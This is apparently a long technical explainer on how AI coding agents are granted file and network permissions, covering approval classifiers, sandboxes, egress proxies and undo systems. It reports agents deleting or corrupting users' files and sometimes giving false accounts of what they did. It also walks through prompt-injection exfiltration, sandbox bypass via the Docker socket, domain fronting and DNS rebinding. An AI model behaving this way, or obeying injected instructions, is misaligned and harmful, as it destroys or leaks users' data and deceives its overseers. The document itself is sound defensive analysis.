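It is also doubtful that the misses are independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the branch's history. A classifier that misreads a request once will probably misread it again for the next similar action. If all five actions always shared one outcome, the chance of any getting through would be only 17 per cent, but all five would get through together. The average number getting through would still be 0.85, the same as if the misses were independent. Retries raise the chance that an action gets through, because a blocked agent may try another route that the classifier misses.

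besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with a far worse result. It used 128 scenarios based on four chores, including cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs, with instructions of varying precision. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81 per cent. Counting only the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70 per cent of the unsafe ones, so part of the problem lies in what auto mode allows without review. This is a second-hand account, and a model labelled the actions with some human checking, so the figures need caution. The scenarios do concentrate on unclear consent, though, which is where Anthropic itself finds most of the classifier's errors.

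Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

### Codex auto-review

In Codex, a second agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The file and network limits stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without needing approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

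The reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them, and it always refuses critical ones. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Unlike auto mode's classifier, the reviewer receives tool output and the agent's visible messages. This gives it more information for judging an action, but also means that injected text can reach it.

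In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of overeager actions. It refused 99.3 per cent of actions caused by prompt injection in three attack categories: running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The 90.3 per cent figure isn't comparable with auto mode's 83 per cent, which comes from real cases. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

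Anthropic commissioned the security-testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Anthropic also reports that, with approvals switched off, an average of 0.09 per cent succeeded against its latest models and 19.03 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks left to prevent, and its perfect score mainly reflects the models' own resistance. Codex's auto-review and sandbox together cut successful attacks by about two-thirds.

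### Whether to remember an approval

NVIDIA says an application should ask for confirmation every time an action would break the sandbox's limits, and should never store an approval for later use. Suppose a user has a good reason to let the agent change the file of commands that the shell runs at startup. If the application remembers the approval, an injected instruction could later make the agent put malicious code in the same file without a prompt appearing.

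The objection is that repeated prompts drive people to grant much more access. By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. By the fifty-first prompt of the day, testers refused only 5 per cent of dangerous commands, which suggests that asking again offers little protection by that point.

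NVIDIA acknowledges that people start approving prompts out of habit, and relies on a sandbox and narrow allowlists to keep prompts rare. An allowlist entry is a lasting grant, like a stored approval, but someone writes it deliberately and can limit it to one server or one key. A stored approval comes from a click in the middle of a task and may cover more than the user intended, so its scope matters as much as whether it is stored. When Codex's reviewer refuses an action, the user can approve a single retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks it again.

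Even correctly approved access can become a problem over time. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each action correctly from keeping an agent's authority minimal for as long as a grant lasts. An agent can pass every check and still hold access left over from a job it has finished. Anthropic also warns that the operator of a remote tool can change it after the user has approved it. The stored approval then applies to a version that nobody has reviewed.

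### Settings that took effect before consent

Approval also fails if the software runs code before the user approves it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which allowed code to run before the user had agreed. Claude Code shows a prompt for users to confirm that they trust a newly opened folder, but it loaded the folder's settings during startup, before showing the prompt. Those settings could define a hook that started a program automatically, so a stranger's repository could run code on a developer's computer without consent.

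The access was too wide because files in an untrusted folder could start programs. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the folder before it reads or runs the project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to be as suspicious of opening a project as they are of a request from the internet. However, a user who accepts the folder without checking it still accepts its hooks.

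### Deriving permissions from the task

If software could work out what each task needs, it could grant just that and ask for approval less often. Leaving the choice to the agent doesn't work well. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases.

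*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines a permission as a resource plus an action. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission to read the calendar for June 2026 covers every day in June but not July. Before each call, AC4A works out what the call needs, subtracts what the user has granted, and refuses the call if anything remains. The same permissions apply in a browser, where AC4A covers the parts of a page that the agent isn't allowed to see. Users can write permissions themselves or have a model infer them. In one mode, the model also grants them without asking the user, which Sharma and Grossman describe as not secure at all.

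Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A with a simple game and a flight booking. With permission only to read June's calendar, the agent couldn't read July's or add an event in June. Booking a flight required permission for that flight, and reading the credit card required a separate permission. The tests show that the rules work as intended, but Sharma and Grossman report neither an attack success rate nor a share of completed tasks. Permissions also last until the user removes them, so an agent with permission to change one event could later delete another on the same day.

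*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses rules about tool calls. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. A model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes a revision after each tool result. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the revision would allow any call that the current rules don't. If it would, the revision needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect automatically.

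In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list contained in an email.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the chat service Slack. The revision adds three tools, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The next revision restricts messages to that name and takes effect automatically.
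4. One of the recent emails contains an injected request to forward the inbox. Adding the tool for sending email would be an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with injected instructions, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. The software approved every expansion automatically in these tests, so the reduction came from the rules the model drafted, not from the approval step. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero. That result depends on careful review, which Anthropic's testers suggest few users would provide, though only 6 per cent of revisions needed approval. Refusing all expansions was the most secure automatic setting,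 but it would have stopped the to-do list task at its second step.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attacker can still manipulate the text of an answer. It also warns that injected text may lead the model to loosen the policy. The solver prevents this only if somebody refuses the expansion. CapScope, a coding harness described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), avoids this problem by setting an upper limit for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Injected text in those sources therefore can't influence the limit, but the limit also can't take into account a legitimate need that emerges halfway through the task.

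*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) argues that enforcement can't offer rigorous guarantees if a language model takes part in it. Its policies use OAuth scopes, the labels that limit what an access token for an online service can do. Some scopes include others, and MiniScope searches for the set with the lowest cost under a numerical model. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best set. Either permission to read every calendar or permission to edit a single one might be enough for a task. Neither includes the other, so the choice depends on the costs that someone has assigned.

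These systems are hard to compare because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes, researchers have no agreed way to evaluate them. The paper proposes measuring wrongly refused actions, user burden and delays as well as prevented attacks.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user study and a model that predicted participants' permission decisions with 85.1 per cent accuracy, or 94.4 per cent where it was confident. Without a user's earlier decisions, accuracy was 66.9 per cent, and one to four examples raised it by 10.8 per cent. An application could act on the confident predictions and ask the user about the rest. But accuracy here means agreement with the user, so a model trained on the decisions of people who approve 97 per cent of prompts would also reproduce their mistakes. The measure also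 counts wrongly refusing a harmless request the same as wrongly granting a dangerous one.

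## File access

File access includes reading, creating, changing and deleting files. Codex's `write` value covers the last three together, but each action can cause a different kind of damage, so separate permissions are worth the effort.

| Permission | Damage if the model errs or follows an attacker | Example from the report assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Disclosure | Customers' data and the API key enter the model's input |
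| Creating | Lasting influence, if another program later runs or obeys the new file | A new instruction file changes how the next session behaves |
| Changing | Corruption, and lasting influence if the file holds settings or instructions | A wrong figure in an old spreadsheet reappears in every later report |
| Deleting | Loss | The analyst's notes disappear |

A backup can restore a deleted or corrupted file, but nobody can reverse a disclosure. If the model runs on another company's servers, reading a file also sends its contents there. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that the company's servers process any local file that a cloud session opens.

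### What agents have done to people's files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing file access. (In "YOLO mode", an agent runs with all approval prompts off.) Confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack is described in 207 of the reports. In 44 per cent of those, the agent wrote bad content, for example by emptying a file or replacing real data with invented data. It deleted files in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent.

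Where the outcome is known, 40 per cent of cases involved some permanent loss and another 29 per cent took substantial work to repair. In 42 per cent, the harm reached beyond the project folder. In 68 per cent of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11 per cent it gave a false account of events.

Most of this damage did not involve an attacker. Of all 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 to a wrong action by the model and 21 to prompt injection. One agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because an unquoted "~" refers to that folder in the shell. Written instructions did not reliably help. In 38 reports the model did not follow them, and in 28 the harness had removed them from the model's input when it shortened a long conversation.

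These figures are shares of public complaints, so they don't measure how often agents damage files. They probably understate leaks, since users won't report a leak they haven't noticed. An AI agent labelled most of the reports, though the researchers checked its output.

### How software decides a path request

A file permission rule names a path, but a program can refer to the same file by many different paths. The software therefore has to work out which file a request would reach before it looks for a matching rule.

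Suppose the report assistant works in `/home/ana/report` under three Codex-style rules: `deny` for `/home/ana`, `read` for `/home/ana/report` and `write` for `/home/ana/report/output`. The report folder contains `latest`, a symbolic link that points to `/home/ana/customers`. The model outputs a request to read `output/../latest/march.csv`.

1. *Make the path absolute.* The harness joins the request to the working folder and gets `/home/ana/report/output/../latest/march.csv`.
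2. *Resolve relative parts and links.* Two dots mean the parent folder, so `output/..` leads back to `/home/ana/report`. The link then leads to the customers folder, and the real file is `/home/ana/customers/march.csv`.
3. *Find the most specific rule.* Only the rule for `/home/ana` covers this file.
4. *Apply the rule.* Its value is `deny`, and the harness refuses.
5. *Enforce the same decision in the operating system.* A script can open the file without asking the harness, so the sandbox must refuse it too.

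If the harness skipped the second step, it would apply `write` because the path begins with the output folder. The assistant could then overwrite the customer file as well as read it. Removing the two dots alone would not be enough, because `/home/ana/report/latest/march.csv` still looks like a file in the report folder. UT Austin's course slides give a similar example of a link inside a code project that leads to a payroll folder. Their fix is a few lines of Python that resolve the path, then refuse anything outside the permitted folder.

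Claude Code checks both the path that the model requested and the file it leads to. According to Anthropic, an allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. The path in a rule can also contain a link. On a Mac, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, and older versions of Claude Code did not apply a deny rule for `/etc` to a request that used `/private/etc`. Anthropic fixed this by also applying such rules to the real location.

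Another process could also change a link after the program checks the path but before it opens the file. Claude Code's file tools therefore confirm, when they open the file, that the path still leads to the location they checked.

The fifth step covers file access that the harness can't detect, such as a Python script that opens files itself. Claude Code applies its file rules to its own tools and to shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not to a command that searches a whole folder without naming the forbidden file. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which shell commands bypassed limits that applied only to the built-in tools.

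An administrator also has to put the rule in the right place. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, a read ban in the sandbox settings does not apply to the built-in Read tool. A ban in the permission rules covers that tool, and it also covers sandboxed commands because of the path merging described earlier.

### Patterns that miss files

A Codex rule that denies `**/*.env` can miss files on Linux and Windows, because Codex may list the matches only down to a set depth before it starts the sandbox. The profile's author can instead write out each level, as `*.env`, `*/*.env` and `*/*/*.env`. These three patterns cover the workspace root and two levels of folders below it, so they miss a file at `services/billing/test/local.env`, which is three levels down.

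A list made in advance also can't include files that don't exist yet. If a setup script creates `local.env` after the sandbox has started, the file presumably stays readable until Codex makes a new list. OpenAI's documentation doesn't discuss this case, but this behavior follows from how Codex collects matches.

Patterns also depend on file names. `**/*.env` doesn't match `.env.local`, and it would protect the analyst's API key only if the name of the file containing it ended in `.env`. Denying access to a whole folder is more reliable. The analyst could put all thirteen sensitive files in one folder, and the rule would also cover anything added later. Moving that folder out of the workspace would be better still, because its protection would no longer depend on a rule inside the workspace.

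### Mount modes in Claude Cowork

To mount a folder is to make it visible inside another environment, such as a virtual machine. In May 2026 Anthropic described three modes in which Cowork can mount a user's folder. If the analyst mounted the whole folder of 400 files, they would have these effects:

| Mode | What it would prevent | What the assistant could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Corrupting, adding or deleting files, but also saving the report in the folder | Read all 400 files |
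| Read-write without deletion | Deleting files | Read all 400 files, change any of them and add new ones |
| Read-write | Nothing inside the folder | Read, change and delete all 400 files |

None of these modes prevents the customers' data or the key from being read. It would be better for the analyst to mount two folders: one containing the 387 ordinary files, read-only, and an empty one for output, read-write without deletion. The other thirteen files would stay unmounted. A bad instruction could then damage the new report but not the notes it is based on.

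A program that is banned from deleting files but allowed to change them can usually still erase a file's contents, and the user loses as much as if the file were deleted. Anthropic does not explain how Cowork's mode handles this. The output folder and any other folder the assistant can change therefore still need a backup or version history.

Cowork also asks for explicit permission before permanently deleting a file, in every approval mode. Anthropic still advises users to keep backups and set up a dedicated working folder. New Cowork tasks on the Pro and Max plans now run in the cloud and can reach only the local folders the user has connected through the desktop app. This protects the rest of the computer from the code Claude runs, but files in a connected folder are as exposed as before.

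In the version of Claude Desktop that runs on third-party model platforms, administrators can list the folders that users may attach and make individual folders read-only. Anthropic warns against listing the home folder, even as read-only, because it contains login keys that Claude could read. The read-only setting doesn't stop Claude from changing a folder in coding sessions, which follow different rules.

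Claude Code has an extra check for `rm` and `rmdir` commands aimed at a critical location, such as the home or working folder, and no allow rule can approve a command that it recognises. Anthropic says the check can miss some commands and doesn't cover other programs that delete files. A sandbox can protect the home folder from these deletions too, but sandboxed commands can still delete the working folder because they need to write there.

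### Writes that other programs later run or obey

Some files have effects long after an agent writes them. An agent that can't run programs outside its sandbox may still be able to edit a file that another program will later run outside the sandbox.

| Kind of file | What happens to it later |
|---|---|
| Shell startup files, such as `.zshrc` | The shell runs them when the user opens a terminal |
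| Hooks and scripts in skills | The harness runs them on certain events, often outside the sandbox |
| MCP configuration | The harness runs the commands it contains to start local servers |
| Settings of other tools, such as `.gitconfig` | The tool may send data to an address named in them |
| Instruction and memory files | The model reads them in later sessions |

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block writes outside the workspace, but only recommends blocking reads there. It makes this distinction because writing outside the workspace can let an attacker escape the sandbox or keep control after the session ends. It also assumes that network limits will stop stolen data from leaving.

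Instruction and memory files are harder to judge than programs because they contain ordinary prose. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved in one of them returns every time the agent starts. The instruction then affects every later session until somebody finds and removes it.

Under NVIDIA's rule, only the user may change an agent's configuration, and only by hand. The rule covers hooks, MCP settings, skills and instruction files, and it would also prevent accidents. In one case from Zhong and colleagues, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with the user's server settings and access tokens.

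The rule is somewhat inconvenient for users, who can't ask the agent to install a connector, fix a broken hook or add a lesson from today's work to its instruction file. A developer can make such edits by hand in a minute or two, but someone who chose the agent because they don't write code may not be able to make them at all. As a compromise, the agent can draft the change in an ordinary file for the user to copy across. This keeps a person in charge of the change, but if users don't read what they copy, it is no safer than approving changes unread.

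Claude Code is less strict. It has a list of protected paths, including `.git`, `.claude`, shell startup files and the settings of several build tools, and ordinary allow rules can't approve writes to them in advance. In modes that prompt, the user can approve a change, and the prompt may include an option to allow edits to the `.claude` folder for the rest of the session. In modes that use the classifier, it usually decides whether to allow the write. If the user has turned off permission checks altogether, Claude Code doesn't prompt.

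This lets people use Claude to maintain its own setup, but the protection then depends on approval, which the approval studies found to be weak. The list also leaves out some files that NVIDIA would protect. Anthropic exempts the Markdown files in Claude's automatic memory folder, except in a restricted session, and doesn't list `CLAUDE.md`, the main instruction file. Memory is of little use to an agent that can't update it, but an injected instruction can persist in these files.

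No list of protected files can be complete for a coding agent, because the agent's job is to write code that somebody will run. OpenAI warns that other tools or users may later run an agent's scripts and build steps outside the original sandbox. Protecting configuration prevents files from running unnoticed. Ordinary code can be reviewed before it is run, or also run in a sandbox.

### Document search as file access

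An assistant can also read text from files through an index, a database that software can search quickly. Many companies copy the text of their documents into one. When an employee asks a question, the application finds relevant passages in the index and adds them to the model's input, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The employee never opens the original document, so its permissions don't apply unless the application copies or checks them.

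NVIDIA's *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* describes three ways in which such a search commonly returns text that the user has no right to see:

- *The source permissions are wrong.* Someone shared a confidential document with the whole company by mistake, and the index reproduces the mistake. Few people may have come across the document before, but a search will find it.
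- *The indexing program's token is too broad.* The program can read every document, and the index doesn't faithfully record who may open which. Like Hardy's compiler, the application then uses its own authority to serve a user who has less.
- *The permissions in the index are out of date.* The owner has withdrawn someone's access, but the index hasn't caught up.

The third fault could affect the analyst even after a careful clean-up. If the company indexed the folder while it still held the customer files, their text would stay in the index after the files were moved, and colleagues could find it until the next update. Checking each result against the source's current permissions would prevent this but slow the search.

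Write access to the index needs limits too. If the index includes a user's email, anyone who can email that user can add text to it, and a later search may pass that text to the model. An attacker can write the text to target a narrow topic, which makes it hard to detect. NVIDIA says this access is difficult to restrict because summarising incoming mail is often the purpose of the application. It suggests keeping external mail as a separate source, and letting users search only their own documents or those from their organisation. For subjects such as personnel policy, a company can keep an authoritative set of documents that few people can change.

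### Staging and undoing changes

Permissions have to be set correctly before an agent acts. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that also lets people and agents see and undo the effects of a command. Their prototype, YoloFS, is a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the user's real files.

YoloFS first *stages* every change. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and lets the command change the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS only marks the path as absent. A table called the override tree records what the agent should find at each changed path: a stored copy, a real file from another location, or nothing. The agent works as if its changes were real, but the user's files stay as they were. At the end, the user sees a list of changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit them. If it edits a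 shell startup file, for example, the user's own shell still runs the old version until the user commits the change.

YoloFS also takes a *snapshot* after each command by adding a marker to a journal of changes. If a later command changes a stored copy from an earlier snapshot, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. To go back to a snapshot, it replays the relevant journal entries and builds a new override tree. The abandoned changes remain in the journal, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

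A read can't be undone, so YoloFS controls reading with *progressive permission*. Each path can have one of five rules: allow, ask, ask before writing, read-only or deny. When a command reaches a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path and the operation. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access. The user's answer can become a rule for that path that applies to every command. Codex, by contrast, offered in one example to stop asking about `sed -i`, which can edit any file.

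Existing tools have limits when used to undo an agent's changes to files. Git, the most widely used version control system, can restore earlier versions only of files it tracks, which usually exclude those containing secrets. An agent can also delete Git's history. OverlayFS, a part of Linux that holds changes in a separate layer, copies a whole file just to rename it. It needs another layer for each snapshot, and in tests it failed at about 50 layers.

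To test whether agents would notice hidden damage, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a formatter or a build, also deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code on its own prevented the damage in one task, where it inspected the program and asked first. With YoloFS, it received a summary of file changes after each command and noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, including one where a script copied source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job. The user could still have rejected those changes before committing them.

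A second test used 112 simple file operations, some of them outside the project folder:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average user interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS halved the interruptions for Claude Code, but Codex needed no more interruptions than YoloFS and completed slightly more tasks. YoloFS's advantage over Codex on these simple operations is therefore the ability to undo changes.

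The added overhead was small. Reading and writing a large file took about as long as on Linux's standard Ext4 file system. In a trial based on real work on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

The evidence on safety is more limited. The 11 projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code each, and all the YoloFS runs used one model. With so few tasks, 8 successes in 11 are compatible with a true success rate of about 43 to 90 per cent. Nobody tested the final review on people. A list of changed files is easier to understand than a shell command, but a user facing hundreds of changes may commit them as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

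YoloFS also can't undo actions outside the file system, such as sending an email or deleting a database record. In the tests, it let the agent read files inside the project without asking, so those settings would not protect the analyst's thirteen sensitive files.

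## Network access

Network access lets a program exchange data with other computers, and sometimes with other programs on the same computer. Developers usually limit it with a list of permitted domains, but the domain is one of five things a network permission can specify.

### The parts of a network permission

| Part | What it limits | A narrow setting for the report assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Which servers a program can contact, and on which ports (numbered entry points) | The two sites with public figures, on the port for encrypted web traffic |
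| Calling program | Which programs can use the connection | Python |
| Kind of request | Whether a program can only fetch data or also submit, change and delete it | Fetching only |
| Credentials | In whose name the request goes out | A read-only token, if a site requires one |
| Incoming connections | Whether other computers can contact the application | None |

Products differ in how many network limits a developer can set. A Codex permission profile limits destinations. Codex's cloud service, which runs tasks on OpenAI's machines, can also limit the kind of request. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a user can restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that programs use to fetch data or ask about it. Codex then blocks the methods for submitting, changing and deleting data. This protects the server's data better than the data the agent can access, because a GET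 request can still send out a secret in its URL.

OpenShell can also limit which programs may connect to a destination. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, a connection goes through only if the destination and the program both match entries in the same block of the policy. In NVIDIA's example, a block lets the installers pip and uv contact the two servers of PyPI, Python's public package registry. That block doesn't let other programs in the sandbox contact those servers.

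A program's file name would be weak evidence of its identity, since an agent might put a different program under the same name. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a stricter check, in which OpenShell computes a digital fingerprint of each program when it first detects the program running, and blocks the connection if the fingerprint later changes. If someone replaced a program before its first use, the replacement would presumably pass.

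The limit also works poorly for interpreters, because OpenShell identifies the executable but not the script it runs. Permission for Python to contact the two statistics sites therefore covers every Python script the model writes. OpenShell can also authorise a connection based on the program that launched the caller, so an entry for a general-purpose launcher may cover much more than its author intended.

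Agents seldom need to accept incoming connections, even when they use services inside a company's network. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* describes cloud agents that reach private services through an authenticated tunnel. With one of the recommended tools, a connector inside the company's network opens an outgoing connection to the tunnel provider. The agent sends its requests through that connection, so the private service never has to accept traffic from the public internet.

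### The blast radius of an open connection

Exfiltration is the most obvious danger. NVIDIA treats every permitted server as a possible route out for workspace files, credentials and the conversation itself.

Network access also lets data in. Coding agents routinely install packages, and installing a package can run its author's code. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends allowing installation only from vetted repositories. OpenAI also warns that an agent may bring in code under a licence incompatible with the user's project.

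Outbound network access can also give an attacker remote control, because malicious code inside the sandbox can connect to the attacker's server and take commands from it. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't prevent this, because the connection starts from inside.

NVIDIA's red team spent six months attacking various agents, most of them connected to chat services. Where operators tightly limited outgoing traffic, the testers had to work through the agent itself for every step. They had to keep it cooperative, get past output filters and start again when it began to refuse, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. NVIDIA gives no controlled measurement of this effect, such as times or success rates with and without the limits. Even with these limits, the testers obtained secrets by persuading agents to display them in the chat.

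The last danger is that an outsider who controls the agent can use it to reach internal services. An agent on a company's network may be able to contact databases and administration pages that outsiders can't. Machines rented from a cloud provider usually also have a metadata service, which answers at a fixed local address and may hand out credentials for the machine.

### One request through an egress proxy

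Egress is network traffic that leaves an application's environment. An egress proxy receives this traffic, checks it against the policy, and forwards or refuses it. The proxy should run outside the sandbox so that code inside can't change it.

Suppose the assistant's Python script requests `https://figures.example/march.csv`, and the site requires a token. With a proxy like OpenShell's, the request goes through seven steps.

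1. *Reach the proxy.* The sandbox has no direct connection to the internet. In Claude Code's sandbox, according to Anthropic, the only way out is a local socket that leads to the proxy. OpenShell gives its virtual machines no network device at all. A script that ignores the proxy settings gets no connection.
2. *Match the domain and program.* The policy lets Python contact `figures.example` on this port, so the request continues. The proxy refuses any domain that the policy doesn't list.
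3. *Look up the name.* Computers connect to numerical addresses, so the proxy asks the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, for the site's address.
4. *Check the address.* It is a public address. If the name led to a forbidden local or private address, the proxy would refuse the connection even though the domain is on the list.
5. *Inspect the request.* The proxy decrypts the traffic, confirms that the request inside is for the same site, and checks that it only fetches data.
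6. *Insert the credential.* The script has sent a placeholder. The proxy replaces it with the real token, which the script never receives.
7. *Forward the request.* The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it on.

When OpenShell refuses a connection to an unlisted server, it shows the request to an operator. If the operator approves it, OpenShell adds the server to the policy until someone destroys the sandbox.

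Some proxies skip the fifth step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's proxy by default relies on the site name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Because large hosting companies serve many sites from shared machines, a program may be able to supply a permitted site's name while sending the encrypted request to another site (domain fronting). OpenShell prevents this by comparing the supplied name with the one in the encrypted request. For users who need stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts traffic.

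When the proxy decrypts traffic, it handles everything in plain text, including passwords, and every program in the sandbox has to accept the proxy's certificate as genuine. Some services also require the program to present its own certificate, which doesn't work through such a proxy. An operator can exempt these services from decryption in OpenShell, but the proxy then can't inspect requests to them or insert credentials.

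### Name lookup and private addresses

A policy lists domain names, but the owner of a domain decides which address its name leads to. The owner of a permitted domain could point it at a database inside the user's company, and a proxy that checked only the name would let the agent connect. The address therefore needs its own check.

Even that check can fail if the domain's owner changes its address after the proxy has checked it but before the connection opens, which is called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. A complete fix would make the connection use the exact address that passed the check. Codex also blocks domain names whose lookup fails or times out. OpenAI advises anyone who expects hostile DNS to add limits at a lower level of the network.

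A program with unrestricted access to DNS can send out data in the names it looks up, without connecting to a website, because DNS may pass each name to a server run by the domain's owner. OpenShell prevents this for unlisted domains by looking up a name only after the policy has allowed the connection.

Network rules also depend on who answers the name lookup. OpenRouter, a company that offers access to many models and runs code for them, provides lookups from its own platform, and a container's configuration can't override them. OpenShell also does its own lookup outside the sandbox, and uses the sandbox's list of names only when the operator has also listed the permitted addresses. NVIDIA warns that an agent with write access to system folders could change how names resolve, so a careless file permission can weaken a network rule.

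Codex and OpenShell draw the line around local addresses differently:

| Address | Codex with its network proxy on | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| The machine itself ("loopback") | Blocked unless the policy lists `localhost` or the exact address | Always blocked |
| The private network | Blocked unless the policy lists the exact address; a name that leads there stays blocked unless the user turns the guard off | Allowed for a server that the user's policy lists by its exact name; wildcard entries also need a list of permitted addresses |
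| The link-local range, which includes the usual metadata address | Blocked unless the policy lists the exact address | Always blocked |

OpenShell's rule for private networks is more convenient because an operator can permit an internal server by name, but it places more trust in whoever controls that name. Codex's rule is stricter, but it can interfere when developers test a web server on their own machine, which they often need to do. OpenAI's published settings for its own staff turn on the option for wider local access so that Codex can work with `localhost`.

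Programs that listen for connections on the user's machine often skip authentication because their developers assume that only the user can reach them, but an agent can reach them too. Anthropic's advice to distrust newly opened projects also covers connections to these programs.

### Control sockets

Programs on one machine can also communicate through Unix sockets, which look like files and have no domain name. A domain allowlist doesn't apply to them, so they need their own allowlist. Codex allows no Unix sockets by default.

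The best-known case is the socket that controls Docker, a system for running containers. Docker's background service normally runs with administrator rights, so a program that can send it commands can have it start a container with access to the whole disk. Permission to use this socket can therefore amount to control of the host, the machine outside the sandbox. The sandbox still confines the agent's own process, but Docker carries out the agent's commands outside the sandbox. Like Hardy's compiler, Docker acts with its own rights, which are far broader than the compiler's.

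Anthropic warns that allowing access to the Docker socket can lead to a sandbox bypass, and OpenAI calls such sockets a "local escape hatch". Neither company forbids them, because some development work needs containers. Running the agent in a virtual machine with its own Docker service is safer, because control of Docker then gives control of only that virtual machine. When socket access is on, Codex keeps its proxy reachable only from the same computer so that other computers can't use it to send commands to local services.

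### How files left Claude Cowork

The proxy for Claude Cowork's virtual machine blocks almost all domains but has to permit `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork can't function without calling Anthropic's service. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, a security company showed that a user's files could be sent out through that domain.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property documents, then adds a file found online that contains hidden instructions. When the user asks Claude to analyse the documents, Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers to Anthropic's file storage. The instructions supply the attacker's API key, so the document goes to the attacker's account. Cowork never asks the user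 to approve anything.

In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (14 January 2026), Willison pointed out that the domain list existed to prevent this kind of leak. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list, so nothing in the sandbox malfunctioned.

PromptArmor gave its main demonstration with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but in a separate test the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records by the same route. The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in the claude.ai chat application before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but didn't fix the problem. Anthropic advised Cowork users to keep sensitive files away from the product and watch for suspicious actions, which is a lot to expect of people who don't write code.

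Anthropic's eventual fix added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API. Each virtual machine has its own session token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic placed this proxy inside the virtual machine because only the virtual machine has information about where a request came from. Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. But code in the virtual machine can presumably interfere with a proxy there more easily than with one outside.

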